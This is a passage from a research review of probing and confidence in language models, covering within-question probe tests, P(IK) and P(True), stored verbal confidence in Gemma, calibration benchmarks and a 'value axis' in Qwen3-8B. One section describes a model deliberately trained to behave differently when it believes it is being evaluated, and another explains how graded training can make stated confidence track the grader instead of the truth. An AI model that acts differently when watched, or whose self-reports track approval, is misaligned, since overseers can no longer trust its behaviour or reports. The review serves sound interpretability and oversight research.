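Balancing the sample in this way makes difficulty a stronger clue, because it leaves out the intermediate problems. Predicting "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one would have been 76.5% accurate, about the same as the probe, with an AUROC of about 0.77. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing could therefore come from telling easy problems from hard ones. David's baselines, next-token uncertainty and the length of the text so far, had an AUROC of 0.59 at best, but neither measures the difficulty of the problem.

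Some signal remained when David looked at easy and hard problems separately. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, rising to 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens. But problems within each group still differ a lot in difficulty, and with a fifth of the problems held out for testing, the test set would have included only about 22 wrong answers to easy problems.

Of David's 1,500 answers, 566 reached the 512-token limit and about 620 were wrong, so the probe may largely have been predicting which answers would be too long. The same doubt applies to Afzal and colleagues' experiment.

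Bulut ran a close replication of this experiment, using public collections with several attempts at each problem. The pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, very close to David's. Within problems, it was 0.496 and indistinguishable from chance at all ten lengths tested. A further probe designed to find differences within problems detected only a small signal, mainly from three problems that the model rarely failed.

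Failure at four tokens is unsurprising, because many attempts probably begin with the same few words and so have the same hidden states at that point. Failure at every length, however, makes David's result weak evidence of self-assessment.

Bulut also tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, with the analysis fixed in advance. A baseline that used only facts about the question and which model was answering had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen summaries of the model's first 512 tokens, such as its uncertainty and how its hidden states moved, raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the increase was −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate effect is still possible. A direction in the full hidden states might also hold information that these summaries miss.

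### Forty-eight tokens in a looped model

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) compared a probe of hidden states with stronger predictors that read the text. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times instead of once, feeding the last layer's output back into the first, before it produces the next token. Kirin's main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. The probe read three of those layers on each pass.

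The questions were computer-generated logic puzzles. Each gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each of 599 puzzles and looked at the first 48 tokens of each answer, leaving out answers that had already stated a conclusion. The test set contained 412 of the remaining answers, 45 of them wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758. The only surface features in this test were the probabilities the model gave to its own 48 tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.515.

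Those probabilities are a weak baseline, so Kirin also trained classifiers on the text of the question and the same 48 tokens. The hidden-state probe outperformed a classifier that counted words and short runs of letters (0.641) and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.552), but a fine-tuned DeBERTa, another language model, scored slightly higher than the probe (0.770).

The comparison also depends on what counts as the model's answer. Ouro-RLTT often keeps writing after it has given a final answer, so a response may contain "FINAL ANSWER: B" and later end with "FINAL ANSWER: A". Kirin's original labels used the last answer (A in this example). Kirin then relabelled every response by its first final answer (B), which is closer to what a forecast made during the reasoning should predict. This changed 77 of 1,745 labels. The hidden-state probe's AUROC rose slightly to 0.777, but DeBERTa's fell to 0.523.

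That drop is weak evidence that the hidden states hold information the text reader could not find. Relabelling left only 29 wrong answers in the test, one fewer than the minimum Kirin had set in advance, and Kirin trained each reader with only one random seed. The Qwen reader's score rose instead, from 0.552 to 0.617. On a second set of puzzles, which Kirin labelled by the first final answer from the start, DeBERTa reached 0.701 and the probe 0.683. The drop therefore seems more likely to come from an unstable reader than from a lack of information in the text. The probe predicted correctness from the hidden states under both labellings, but the first set of puzzles doesn't settle whether those states contain information that the text lacks.

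Difficulty also explained much of the signal. On the first set, prompt length and the number of steps needed to prove the answer had an AUROC of 0.686 by themselves. The second set had 1,164 harder puzzles, and its baseline combined the token probabilities with six facts about the puzzle. The baseline reached 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). This baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was which option was correct. Kirin included that fact because the hidden states also carried it.

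### Comparing attempts at the same question

A better test compares attempts at the same question. The experimenter picks questions that a model gets right only some of the time, samples many attempts at each, and cuts them all off at the same length before any has stated an answer. A probe trained on other questions then scores the attempts, and the experimenter counts how often it scores a right attempt above a wrong one at the same question. Because both attempts share a question, its difficulty can't help the probe rank them. A strong language model, trained on the same labels, does the same task from the text alone. If the probe clearly does better, the hidden states provide information beyond what a strong reader can get from the text. Steering, which researchers have tried on a direction in Qwen3-8B, is another way to address the objection that probes read only difficulty.

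Even a perfect probe may score low on this test. Suppose half the attempts at a question have a value of 0.8 at the cut and the other half 0.6. A probe that predicted these values exactly would have a within-question AUROC of only about 0.62, because most of the outcomes depend on chance in the rest of the answer. Judging how good a score of 0.6 is would require sampling many continuations from each partial answer to estimate how much the partial answers differ in value.

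Kirin's second set comes closest to this design. It had 73 test pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The hidden-state probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline of token probabilities and puzzle features. This is good evidence that the probe detected something about the particular attempt. But text classifiers did about as well on the same pairs, with 75% for the one based on word and letter counts and 72% for DeBERTa.

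The probe may mostly be detecting haste. In 185 of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. An early sign that the model is about to answer too quickly does concern the answer's prospects, but the model could produce that sign without having judged its reasoning.

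The result has not replicated elsewhere so far. On GSM8K problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs. On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals included chance, but neither ruled out a modest effect.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* has far more data, with at least four attempts at each of 35,854 mathematics problems for two Qwen3 models, but its main comparison pools attempts at different problems. A hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was real but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. After they removed the effects of five variables, including length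 and difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

The same researchers tested more directly whether the probe follows an answer's prospects. They sampled continuations from many points in each wrong attempt. Some attempts became unrecoverable partway through, after which almost no continuation succeeded. Others could still have succeeded from every point checked. A probe that tracked prospects should give the recoverable attempts higher scores at the end. With the larger model, the probe gave the unrecoverable attempt the higher score in 76% of comparisons.

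A second probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on how often the continuations succeeded, got the order right in 60% of comparisons. The states therefore contain some information about an attempt's prospects, but a probe trained only on whether final answers are right may not pick it up. Predicting the values themselves was harder, and another probe, trained on continuations from attempts that were recoverable at the start, had a larger average error than predicting zero every time.

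The text reader in such a test could also be the model itself. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, asked three models whether their own finished answers to mathematics problems were correct, and recorded the probability each gave to "yes". They compared this with a probe on the model's internal activations as it gave its verdict. If people reviewed only the 5% of answers that each method scored lowest, they would find 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors with the probe, depending on the model and dataset. But the probe was trained on labelled answers and the yes-or-no verdict was not, which may explain some of the gap. Gulati and Wunder also point out that their probe could have learned to read either correctness or the model's own opinion, because the two usually agree.

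## Confidence that a model states and confidence that it stores

Researchers asked language models to judge their own answers well before Gulati and Wunder did. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two measures that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its finished answer being right, and P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it assigns to being able to answer a question at all.

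### Two measures from 2022

To measure P(True), the experimenters had the model answer a question. They then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability it gave to "(A)" as the next token. This measurement requires no probe or extra training.

The models had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and were trained only to continue text, so the results do not describe today's assistants. P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, but it was reasonably calibrated with twenty worked examples. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions than for short answers. Agreement among attempts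 is some evidence that an answer is right, so part of this gain may have come from counting how many attempts agreed.

The model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", before it writes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, through an extra output at the question's last token, to predict the share that were right. P(IK) therefore estimates the value of the prompt. This training changed the whole model, whereas training a probe leaves the model's weights fixed. Its success shows that a model can learn to predict which questions it will get right, but not that the model already made this prediction before the training.

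The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, counting a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

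The ranking partly carried over to new tasks, but calibration was often poor there. P(IK) still responded sensibly to new information. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on questions that only A got right. These gaps of about six points are evidence that P(IK) reflects something specific to each model, but the effect is small, like the advantage Ashuach and colleagues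 later found for a model's own hidden states on factual questions.

### When the model computes its confidence

People usually ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked where such statements come from. One hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only on request, by looking back at the question and answer. The other is that it estimates its confidence as it processes the answer, stores that estimate and retrieves it later.

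Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open 62-layer model from Google. The researchers work at Google DeepMind. The prompt showed a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, and a line break, followed by an instruction to pick one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma wrote its rating after the colon.

The test is possible because a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. At the line break, Gemma has therefore processed the question and the answer but nothing about a rating. If the hidden state there contains confidence that Gemma later uses, Gemma must have formed that confidence before the rating was requested.

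Kumaran and colleagues first tried steering. Their direction was the difference between 25 cases with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest, and they added it at one token and one layer. All 50 answers were right, so the direction was not simply the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effect at layers 21–25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30–35. Steering at the very next token after the line break did nothing, and neither did steering at the last token before the answer. (Another steering experiment has raised stated confidence in Qwen3-8B.)

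The researchers then replaced the input for each answer token with an average over other answers, which lowered high ratings to the lowest class. Next, they restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. The recovery was only partial, but the replaced inputs were still affecting every other position.

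A state that helps Gemma rate an answer might contain the answer itself rather than a judgment of it. To separate these possibilities, the experimenters copied the line-break state from one question to another, leaving the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. Inserting the state from a question with a low rating lowered the rating of a question with a high one, and the reverse swap raised the low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption of inserting a state from another question. This is the best evidence that the line-break state carries confidence.

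Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did. The model therefore doesn't need to compute the rating at the colon from the original text. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. In the full prompt, the same block had no effect, probably because the information could reach the colon through the hundred or so tokens in between.

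The other hypothesis may also be partly right. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When only the line break could read it, 40% changed, still well above the control. Some information therefore seems to pass directly from the answer to tokens after the line break, and the model may process part of it after seeing the request. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant route but not the only one.

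The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. But in Magistral, replacing the line-break state with an average did not disrupt the ratings, probably because the model could draw on other copies of the same information. A probe predicted the coming rating increasingly well as the written reasoning went on, and by the last token of the reasoning it did about as well as at the line break. This probe result comes closest in the study to showing a forecast from a partial answer, since the stored estimate in Gemma concerned an answer that was already complete.

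### What the stored confidence contains

A model's stated confidence could simply come from the probabilities it gave to its own answer tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised these probabilities in six ways, including their average and their lowest value. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, meaning they reduced the squared prediction error by 10% compared with always guessing the average rating. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38% of the variance at the best layer.

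They relate this to a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. A model that always writes its most probable token would then have little basis for rejecting what it had just written, since each token was the most probable one when the model wrote it. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after it is chosen. The extra 38% and the failure of steering just before the answer both favour the second-order account.

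But this richer signal is not more accurate. The average token probability predicted whether Gemma's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for its stated confidence. The extra 38% is variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and some of it could reflect bias, such as higher confidence in answers that sound familiar.

A follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), asked Gemma for a yes-or-no verdict on its own answers. Gemma accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for stated confidence and token probabilities combined. The researchers call stated confidence a "lossy readout" of the internal signal. However, the verdicts that the probe predicted so well were usually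 mistaken, since Gemma accepted most of these wrong answers.

The same hidden state also held a little information about whether Gemma could fix a mistake. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance.

The 2026 study of verbal confidence does not settle whether any of this is introspection in a strong sense. A model can check whether an answer fits a question without access to how it produced the answer, and it can check answers from other sources the same way. In the follow-up, Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the experimenters than at rejecting its own. This is partly expected, because a model's own mistakes are ones it found plausible.

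Models also act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that steering confidence changed how often models declined to answer, and attributed 67% of the effect to the shift in confidence itself.

### How well stated confidence matches correctness

Models are overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Confidence that follows accuracy only loosely is enough to produce this pattern. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident on questions it gets right half the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95%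 of the time.

The researchers wanted to vary difficulty without changing the task, so they had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. Each model also gave the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which can be compared with the true chance from official life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated chance was 34%, while the true figure was about 10%. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the other models.

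Newer models differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

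That near tie makes the models' confidence look better than it was, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's confidence therefore did more to separate right answers from wrong ones.

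*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested more recent models on 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. When only the relevant documents were available, GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100. The ratings averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Because the ratings hardly varied, they can't be used to choose which answers to check. Fable 5 used more of the scale. The answers it rated 90 or above had an average rating of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, the accuracy of answers rated 90 or above fell to 89%, while their average rating fell only to 93.5. The automated grader rejected some right answers because of details such as date format, so these figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence.

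A narrower test gave a worse result. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) does not directly add to this evidence, because it asked models how difficult problems were, not how confident they were in their answers. The study gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. A separate prompt told the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, which is closer to P(IK) than to P(True).

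The difficulty ratings predicted success poorly. Their correlation with accuracy was −0.185. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters of problems that models rated easiest, and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest. The claim in the paper's title rests on a smaller result. On average, models rated problems 0.18 points easier when the irrelevant passage was included (p = 0.071). This is too weak to establish that the passage made models more confident, even in the narrow sense of rating problems as easier.

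### Why a self-report is weak evidence for oversight

A model writes "I am 95% sure" in the same way as the rest of its output, and training can change that stated confidence with almost no change in the accuracy of the answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training on stated confidence cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy only rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. That training made stated confidence more reliable, but training that rewards people's approval could make it less reliable if people prefer confident answers.

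Kadavath and colleagues saw an early sign of this when their models became badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Dividing the models' raw token scores by 2.5 largely repaired the calibration. With two options, this correction lowers a 99% probability to 86% but never changes which option is ahead. Much of the damage was therefore to the scale of the scores. They warned that heavier training might do damage that no such correction could undo, and noted that their work did not address models that learn to deceive.

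The wording of the request also affects how much confidence a model states. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number.

A supervisor can measure a model's calibration on questions with known answers and correct for any miscalibration. The correction may fail on the harder questions where help is most needed, because overconfidence grows with difficulty and P(IK) lost its calibration on new tasks. Reading the stored confidence from the hidden states would avoid some distortion in how the model reports it, but training shapes those states too, and a probe trained to predict stated confidence will reproduce any errors in those statements.

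Rewarding honest forecasts seems like a way out. Suppose a model's answer has a probability *q* of being marked right, and the model states a confidence *p*. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. A model trained to minimise this score does best by stating the true probability, but only the probability of being *marked* right. Suppose that certain persuasive answers are correct 60% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of them. The best confidence to state is then 90%, and any calibration test that uses the same grader will find it perfectly accurate.

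## A direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the work is going well

The earlier experiments trained their probes mostly on answers marked right or wrong, and derived the confidence directions from a model's own ratings. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) started from something closer to a reward. They looked for a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that changes when a player in a game does what earns a +1. They then tested the same direction on mathematics and code, without feedback. They define value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals.

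### The guessing game

In each game, the player gets a paragraph from Wikipedia and has to rewrite it to satisfy a hidden criterion. The user replies +1 if the new version satisfies the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. After a +1, or after five failed attempts, the player gets a new paragraph. The criterion stays the same for the whole game.

In the paper's simplified example, the text has to contain a dash. The first paragraph is "The weather's nice today." The player guesses that the criterion might be the past tense, writes "The weather was nice yesterday" and gets −1. It then tries "The weather's nice today – I went to the beach to relax" and gets +1. The second paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich." The player now notes in its reasoning that the criterion is a dash, and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it."

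The axis comes from that last sentence. Jiang and colleagues took Qwen's average hidden state over the words after the dash and subtracted its average over the words before the dash. They did this for 300 games, always using the first new paragraph after the player had discovered the criterion, and averaged the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ_c (h̄_after(c) − h̄_before(c))

Here *c* runs over the N = 300 games. Each layer has its own *v*, and the main experiments use layer 21. To score a new piece of text with T tokens, the researchers compared the hidden state at each token with *v* and took the average:

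score = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, v)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, so a high score means the hidden states point along the axis, whatever their size.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's side of these games in Qwen's style, because real play gives noisy results. Opus was told when to pursue a wrong guess and when to discover the criterion. The 50 criteria concerned either form, such as including a semicolon, or content, such as mentioning a gemstone or a chess term. A program or a separate Opus check verified each rewrite. Qwen then read the finished games as if it had written the player's side.

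The words after the dash come before the user's reply, so the axis can't simply reflect a +1 that has already arrived. It might reflect one that is coming, but if value means the expected score, the dash should have changed it very little. The player had already earned a +1 with a dash and had just written that the criterion was a dash. If such a player goes on to write a dash 95% of the time, the value is 0.95 before the dash and 1 after it. The dash makes a bigger difference to whether the text meets the requirement, so the axis may track that more closely than the expected score.

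### Reading the axis on other tasks

Jiang and colleagues first tested the axis on 25 new criteria. At layers 21 and 22, it distinguished tokens after the word that satisfied the criterion from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95, so the axis is not specific to dashes or gemstones.

Some of that score could come from position, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. If the criterion-satisfying word fell at a random point in paragraphs of equal length, a direction that tracked only a token's position would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The axis does better than this, but testing it on new criteria doesn't rule out an effect of position. A stricter control would keep the paragraph the same and change the earlier feedback so that the dash no longer mattered.

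The researchers also checked which tokens the axis makes more likely when it feeds directly into the model's output. They describe many of the top 30 as "positive encouragement" tokens, such as the Chinese for "figure out a way" and "bonus points". That description is generous, since the two most strongly promoted tokens mean "other issues" and "omission", and the list also includes "again", "mining, etc." and fragments of names.

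The tests on mathematics are more informative. Qwen wrote a solution to each of 455 AIME problems, and the researchers then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" They sampled 100 replies per problem and used the share of "yes" among the yes-or-no replies as Qwen's confidence. The axis's average score over the last ten tokens before the reply separated problems with confidence above 0.5 from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. When the researchers supplied the reply, the axis scored higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, "no" scored higher, so the axis doesn't just respond to affirmative words.

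These results compare the axis with Qwen's verdict on its own answer, not with the answer key, so a wrong answer that Qwen judges correct counts as a positive case. They also don't show when Qwen forms that judgment. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stored confidence right after an answer, before any request for a rating. The ten tokens here come at the end of the prompt for the verdict, so Qwen may have formed its judgment in response to that prompt.

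The backtracking test measures the score while Qwen is still working on a problem. Qwen wrote ten solutions to each AIME problem, and 1,584 of the 4,550 contained a phrase such as "Wait", "Actually" or "Let me recheck". These solutions had lower average scores than the others at comparable points, and their scores dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase. Difficulty could explain the lower averages, since Qwen probably backtracks more on hard problems, but it wouldn't explain the drop, because a problem's difficulty doesn't change partway through a solution.

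This drop looks like a negative prediction error. But Jiang and colleagues did not compare the axis with a predictor that reads only the text, so the drop doesn't show that the hidden states carry any information beyond the text.

For code, they took correct Python solutions to 225 LeetCode problems and compared each with four damaged versions: one with bugs inserted by GPT-4, one with syntax errors, one with its lines in random order, and one with single letters as variable names. Qwen read each version as its own answer. In all four comparisons, the average score on the tokens after the damage was higher for the correct version.

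These differences don't fit a simple measure of correctness. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was 1.05 for shuffled lines and 0.69 for single-letter names, and the paper describes bugs and syntax errors as harder to distinguish. Consistently renaming variables doesn't change a program's output, while a bug can make it wrong, so if the axis mainly tracked whether the code works, bugs should matter more than names. The axis seems to respond at least partly to how orderly or familiar the code looks. A reviewer might also approve less of single-letter names, so this result doesn't rule out that the axis tracks expected approval.

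### Steering confidence, backtracking and comments

Jiang and colleagues then added the axis to Qwen's hidden states at layer 21, at every token of the prompt and the output. They call a push along the axis positive steering and a push in the opposite direction negative steering.

Positive steering along this direction made Qwen say more often that an unfinished AIME solution would probably turn out right, and negative steering made it say so less often. When Qwen was asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, positive steering reduced the number of "yes" replies, so the steering was not just making "yes" more likely. In separate runs where Qwen wrote whole solutions, positive steering made backtracking rarer and negative steering made it more common. General disruption doesn't easily explain these results, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. Steering at several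 later layers, including 23 and 24, gave similar results.

The experiments on the small number-puzzle model did not provide this kind of evidence, because steering had no consistent effect on backtracking.

On the LeetCode problems, positive steering produced fewer lines of code, fewer comments and fewer type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Negative steering produced longer solutions with rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues interpret the shorter solutions as a confident model answering directly without justifying its answer.

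The paper's worked example shows why shorter code should not count as a sign of success. The problem asks whether one string can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. The paper prints one solution each for negative steering, no steering and positive steering. All three wrongly reject turning "ba" into "ab", which takes a single sort. The unsteered solution was already wrong, so steering did not cause the error. But positive steering shortened the code by removing type hints while keeping the wrong algorithm.

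### Training a preference for a word

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether ordinary training could change what scores highly on the axis. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. Training raised the rate at which the copies picked their word from 27% to 88%.

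The researchers then placed each option in the reply and measured its score on the axis. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after. The increase appeared in 44 of the 50 models. The score also rose in ordinary sentences containing the word, by about 25 times as much as it did for the other models' preferred words. In ten models trained to *avoid* a word, that word scored lowest in 21.9% of trials before training and 27.3% after.

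DPO has no explicit target for value, so this is a side effect of training. But the score does not determine the choice. The models picked their word in 88% of trials and it scored highest in only 36.2%, so in at least half of the trials they picked a word that did not have the highest score.

The researchers also asked 20 of the models to solve the LeetCode problems using their preferred word in function and variable names. The solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints than usual, while other words had little effect. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer solutions when they had to use it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the preferred word raises the model's internal value, which makes the model more confident about the unrelated code.

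In one of the researchers' examples, a model solved a problem about ants walking off a plank correctly when it had to use the control word "candle", but not when it had to use its preferred word, "vase". With "candle", it explained its reasoning in comments. With "vase", it wrote four short lines without a comment and mixed up the times for ants walking left and ants walking right. This suggests that using a preferred word could be harmful, but a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate brevity, can't show that preferred words lead to more errors. It would be useful to know how often the solutions passed their tests.

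There is also a simpler explanation for the shorter code. In the paper's example of the word task, the whole reply is one word. If the training replies had the same form, DPO would have rewarded stopping right after a preferred word and penalised stopping right after an avoided one. Preferred words could then lead to shorter text in general, and avoided words to longer text, without any change in confidence. Removing the axis from the hidden states while the model writes code would help distinguish the two explanations. If a preferred word still shortened the code, the effect would not depend on the axis, at least at the layer where it was removed.

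### Prompts that score high before any answer exists

Jiang and colleagues also used the axis to score about 57,000 prompts before the model had written anything. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. The highest scores went to narrow requests with a fixed output format, such as extracting one number from a passage. A third of the prompts in the top quarter asked for information from a supplied text, compared with none in the bottom quarter.

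The bottom of the list included "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?" Their low scores might reflect an expectation that any answer will displease someone, or the lack of an answer that everyone accepts. Requests for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* and a paragraph about a Scottish town also scored among the lowest, so political sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

These patterns were almost absent in the base model, the version of Qwen before it was trained as an assistant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that assistant training created them. But they scored the base model with the axis from the assistant model. If the base model represents the same thing in a slightly different direction, its patterns could look weaker than they are.

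In a further experiment, training Qwen on the answers to either GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised scores for answers to held-out questions from the same benchmark but not for answers to MATH problems. The rise could reflect growing confidence in the trained subject or greater familiarity with the style of the answers.

### Higher value when the model recognises an evaluation

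The result most directly relevant to expected judgment comes from a different model, a version of Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B that Hua and colleagues deliberately made aware of evaluations. They trained it on invented documents describing "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI models. They also trained it to write type hints in its Python code when it believed it was being evaluated and to leave them out when it believed it was deployed.

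Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis from the original Nemotron model, using the same kind of guessing games. They then gave both versions 50 coding questions in two settings. In one, the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) mentioned access to Wood Labs, and the user asked for help. These prompts didn't mention an evaluation. In the other setting, the prompts referred to a deployment.

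At the last token before the answer, the original model's scores were about the same for the Wood Labs and deployment prompts. The evaluation-aware model's scores were higher for the Wood Labs prompts, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7 at layer 26. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random Wood Labs prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt about 69% of the time. The wording of the prompts alone can't explain this difference, because the original model was given the same prompts.

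The researchers offer two explanations. The model may associate evaluation with expected reward, or evaluation may have a clearer criterion for success, since this model had learned that evaluations call for type hints. The second explanation fits the Chatbot Arena result, where precisely specified requests scored highest. One could test it by training the model to follow an equally clear rule in deployment, such as always writing a docstring (a short description at the top of a function). If clarity is the cause, the difference between evaluation and deployment should shrink.

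Familiarity is a third possibility. The model had read many documents about Wood Labs, and Qwen's scores rose for the kind of answers it had trained on. A good control would be a model trained on just as many documents that describe Wood Labs as, say, a furniture company.

The Nemotron axis is also less well tested than Qwen's. On held-out criteria its AUROC was near 0.8, no higher than the 0.83 that position alone could produce under the assumptions above. Steering Qwen towards high value made type hints rarer, whereas the evaluation-aware model writes more type hints in the setting where its value is higher. These results are compatible, because that model had learned that evaluations require type hints, but they mean that the effects of steering Qwen don't predict what a higher score does in another model.

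### Expected reward, confidence or a habit of carrying on

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) notes that value on mathematics problems is the probability of success. Value on these problems is therefore almost the same as confidence. The guessing games don't separate the two either, because if the player succeeds with probability *p*, and feedback is +1 for success and −1 for failure, the expected feedback is 2*p* − 1, which increases with *p*.

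Varying the size of the reward would distinguish a signal for expected reward from a signal for confidence. Suppose one task pays 10 points with a 0.3 chance of success and another pays 1 point with a 0.9 chance. The expected reward is 3 points on the first task and 0.9 on the second, so a signal for expected reward should be higher on the first and a signal for confidence should be higher on the second. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the size of the reward, so their experiments don't favor "expected reward" over "confidence" as a description of the axis.

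It is also unclear whose judgment the axis would predict. The +1 in the games is a user's approval, while the tests on AIME and LeetCode concern correctness. The signal transfers from the games to these tests, so it doesn't require a user who gives feedback. But a check confirmed every +1 in the games, so approval and success coincide there too. A test could separate them by using a user who reliably rewards a particular wrong answer. If the value along the axis rose as the model wrote that answer, the axis would be tracking approval.

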